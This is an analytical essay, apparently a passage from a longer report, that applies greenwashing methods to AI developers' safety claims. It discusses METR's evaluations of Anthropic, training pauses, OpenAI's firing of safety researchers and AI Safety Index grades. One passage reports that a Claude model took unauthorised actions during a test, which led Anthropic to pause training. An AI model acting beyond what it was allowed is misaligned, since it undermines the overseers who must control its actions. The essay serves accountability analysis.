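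Outsiders still cannot check METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published alongside the November review, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. With a range that wide, a reader without the private data can't tell when Anthropic crossed its threshold.

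The terms of access also vary, even at one company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it made no redactions. For the November assessment, METR also got internal data and interviews with staff, and could disclose whether redactions had affected its findings. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but SpaceX and DeepSeek did not take part.

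This creates the same problem that greenwashing accusations have. METR found the discrepancy in Anthropic's report because Anthropic gave it access. A developer that gives outsiders no access will have fewer known discrepancies, so counting them without adjusting for access will reward secrecy.

### Conduct that costs something

Signalling theory treats an action that requires sacrifice as better evidence of sincerity than a statement. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, until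 January, and its main purpose is to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Research continues during the delay, so the next training run can start from better methods. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this wait, if kept up, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, which makes it the more important measure for slowing progress.

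The group wants a much longer pause, so it has some incentive to call these steps inadequate. Its estimate also doesn't measure whether Anthropic is keeping its promise to use the time to improve security and alignment. A developer could do that without slowing the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The promise is not yet due. In January, an assessor should look for evidence that security and alignment have improved, preferably from an evaluator who has seen both before and after.

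However, the low estimate makes the delay a weaker signal. If Anthropic's research hardly slows down, its competitive position may not suffer much either. The cost is then mostly the revenue it loses by releasing a model later, which outsiders can't calculate.

An earlier pause disrupted Anthropic's work more visibly. After two incidents that came to light in July, including one in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during a test, the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it moved about 150 product engineers, equal to about 5% of its staff in May, to security, reliability and privacy teams. Product teams stopped developing new features, and the reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work. *Anthropic pauses some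 AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause, and compares it with OpenAI.

This was a response to incidents that had already embarrassed Anthropic, so it is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than a delay nobody had demanded. It is stronger evidence that the company gave something up, but in both cases the account of what it gave up comes from Anthropic.

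Outsiders can confirm more about Amodei's promise that the company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this work has begun. METR's November assessment, which required extensive internal data, supports the claim. An assessor could reasonably score the promise as kept so far.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some conduct is hard to score because the people involved disagree about what happened. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

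The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said that talking to METR was part of the job and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety.

The researchers may have broken a genuine rule, and firing them may also have made their colleagues more cautious with evaluators. The most useful evidence would be the text of the policy, the messages in question, and how OpenAI has treated employees who shared similar information for reasons unrelated to safety. Until some of that is public, an assessor should score any related promise, such as one to protect staff who raise concerns, as unverifiable.

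The AI Safety Index doesn't reflect the dismissals because its evidence ends in June. It credited OpenAI for being one of only two developers to publish a whistleblowing policy, but its reviewers already thought OpenAI's record did not match the policy. They made the same criticism of Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Whether the grades match the predictions

The previous section's clearest prediction was that developers that need outside capital, OpenAI and Anthropic, would make slightly more cosmetic claims. Their position at the top of the AI Safety Index doesn't contradict this, because the index grades safety practices, and a developer with good practices can still exaggerate them.

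Subtracting one grade in the index from another can roughly approximate the gap between claims and conduct. The "information sharing" grade mostly covers what a developer discloses and which voluntary commitments it has joined. The "current harms" grade covers results such as performance on safety tests and serious incidents. Converting the letter grades to the institute's grade points gives these differences for the six developers (SpaceX's AI division is listed under its earlier name, xAI).

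| Developer | Overall score | Information sharing | Current harms | Difference | Needs outside capital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ (3.3) | B− (2.7) | +0.6 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− (2.7) | C (2.0) | +0.7 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− (2.7) | C (2.0) | +0.7 | No |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ (1.3) | D− (0.7) | +0.6 | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D (1.0) | F (0.0) | +1.0 | Unclear |
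| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− (0.7) | D− (0.7) | 0.0 | Not public |

The two developers that need capital have the same gaps between safety claims and conduct as the two that can fund AI from advertising profits. OpenAI's expert safety committee, which might slightly reduce cosmetic claims, makes no visible difference either. DeepSeek has no gap because it discloses little and also does badly on harms, contrary to the prediction that weaker public scrutiny in China would lead to more cosmetic claims.

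None of this refutes the predictions. The letter grades are rounded averages of a few reviewers' opinions, so a difference of 0.1 is meaningless. Like other scores that subtract performance from disclosure, this one also makes companies look worse for being candid.

Six developers are too few to test these predictions reliably, even with a perfect measure of the gap between safety claims and conduct. If OpenAI and Anthropic had had the two largest gaps, as predicted, they would have been one of 15 possible pairs, so chance alone would produce that result 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% limit. For a characteristic that varies by degree, such as board independence, the correlation with the gap would have to be at least 0.81 to be significant. The strongest correlation in Yu and colleagues' greenwashing data was 0.38, and detecting one of that size reliably takes about 50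 companies.

The developers' characteristics also tend to occur together. Anthropic and OpenAI are the two developers that most clearly need capital and the only two with a trust or foundation that appoints directors. If both had unusually large gaps between their safety claims and their conduct, nobody could tell whether the need for capital or the way directors are appointed was responsible.

### How far the comparison with greenwashing holds

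Secrecy is harder to interpret in AI than in environmental reporting. A factory that hides its emissions usually protects only itself, but a developer that published its security arrangements could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept that this risk may explain some of the low scores for protecting model weights. The risk is a good reason not to treat silence as evidence of guilt. It justifies withholding details from the public, but not from a trusted evaluator who can publish a verdict without them. Secrecy can also serve security and commercial interests at once, as it did when Anthropic withheld METR's evidence from competitors, and readers can't tell how much each motive contributed.

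AI developers also warn the public that their product could be catastrophic, which greenwashers rarely do. A company that wanted only to reassure customers would be unlikely to say this. But a company can warn about AI in general while offering reassurance about itself. Amodei writes that AI brings serious risks, but also that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He also argues that Anthropic's record validates its strategy, and his warning about AI does not make that claim any easier to check.

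A more damaging objection is that AI safety is mostly about harm that has not happened. An environmental researcher can measure a factory's emissions, but an AI developer could keep every promise and still cause a disaster, or break several and cause none. The promise-based measure tests whether a developer is honest about its conduct, not whether that conduct is sufficient, so a small gap between promises and conduct does not mean that a model is safe.

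Competition also makes AI safety promises different from environmental ones. A company that cuts its emissions usually makes the air cleaner whatever its rivals do, but a developer that pauses may let a less careful rival take the lead, so breaking a promise to pause could conceivably be the safer choice. That may be a good argument against making the promise, but it is a weaker excuse for withdrawing it, because the developers already had rivals when they made these pledges, and employees, customers and regulators may have relied on the pledges since.

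The methods for measuring greenwashing therefore apply to AI developers better than the findings on what predicts it. Greenwashing studies cover mainly large listed companies for which the environment is a side issue, whereas some AI developers use safety to attract recruits. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. Such employees might expose an exaggerated claim, which should discourage the company from making one. But if a reputation for safety attracts scarce researchers, the company also has more to gain from exaggerating than a cement maker does. Until someone measures which effect is larger, an assessor should rely much more on a developer's record on past promises than on its finances or board.
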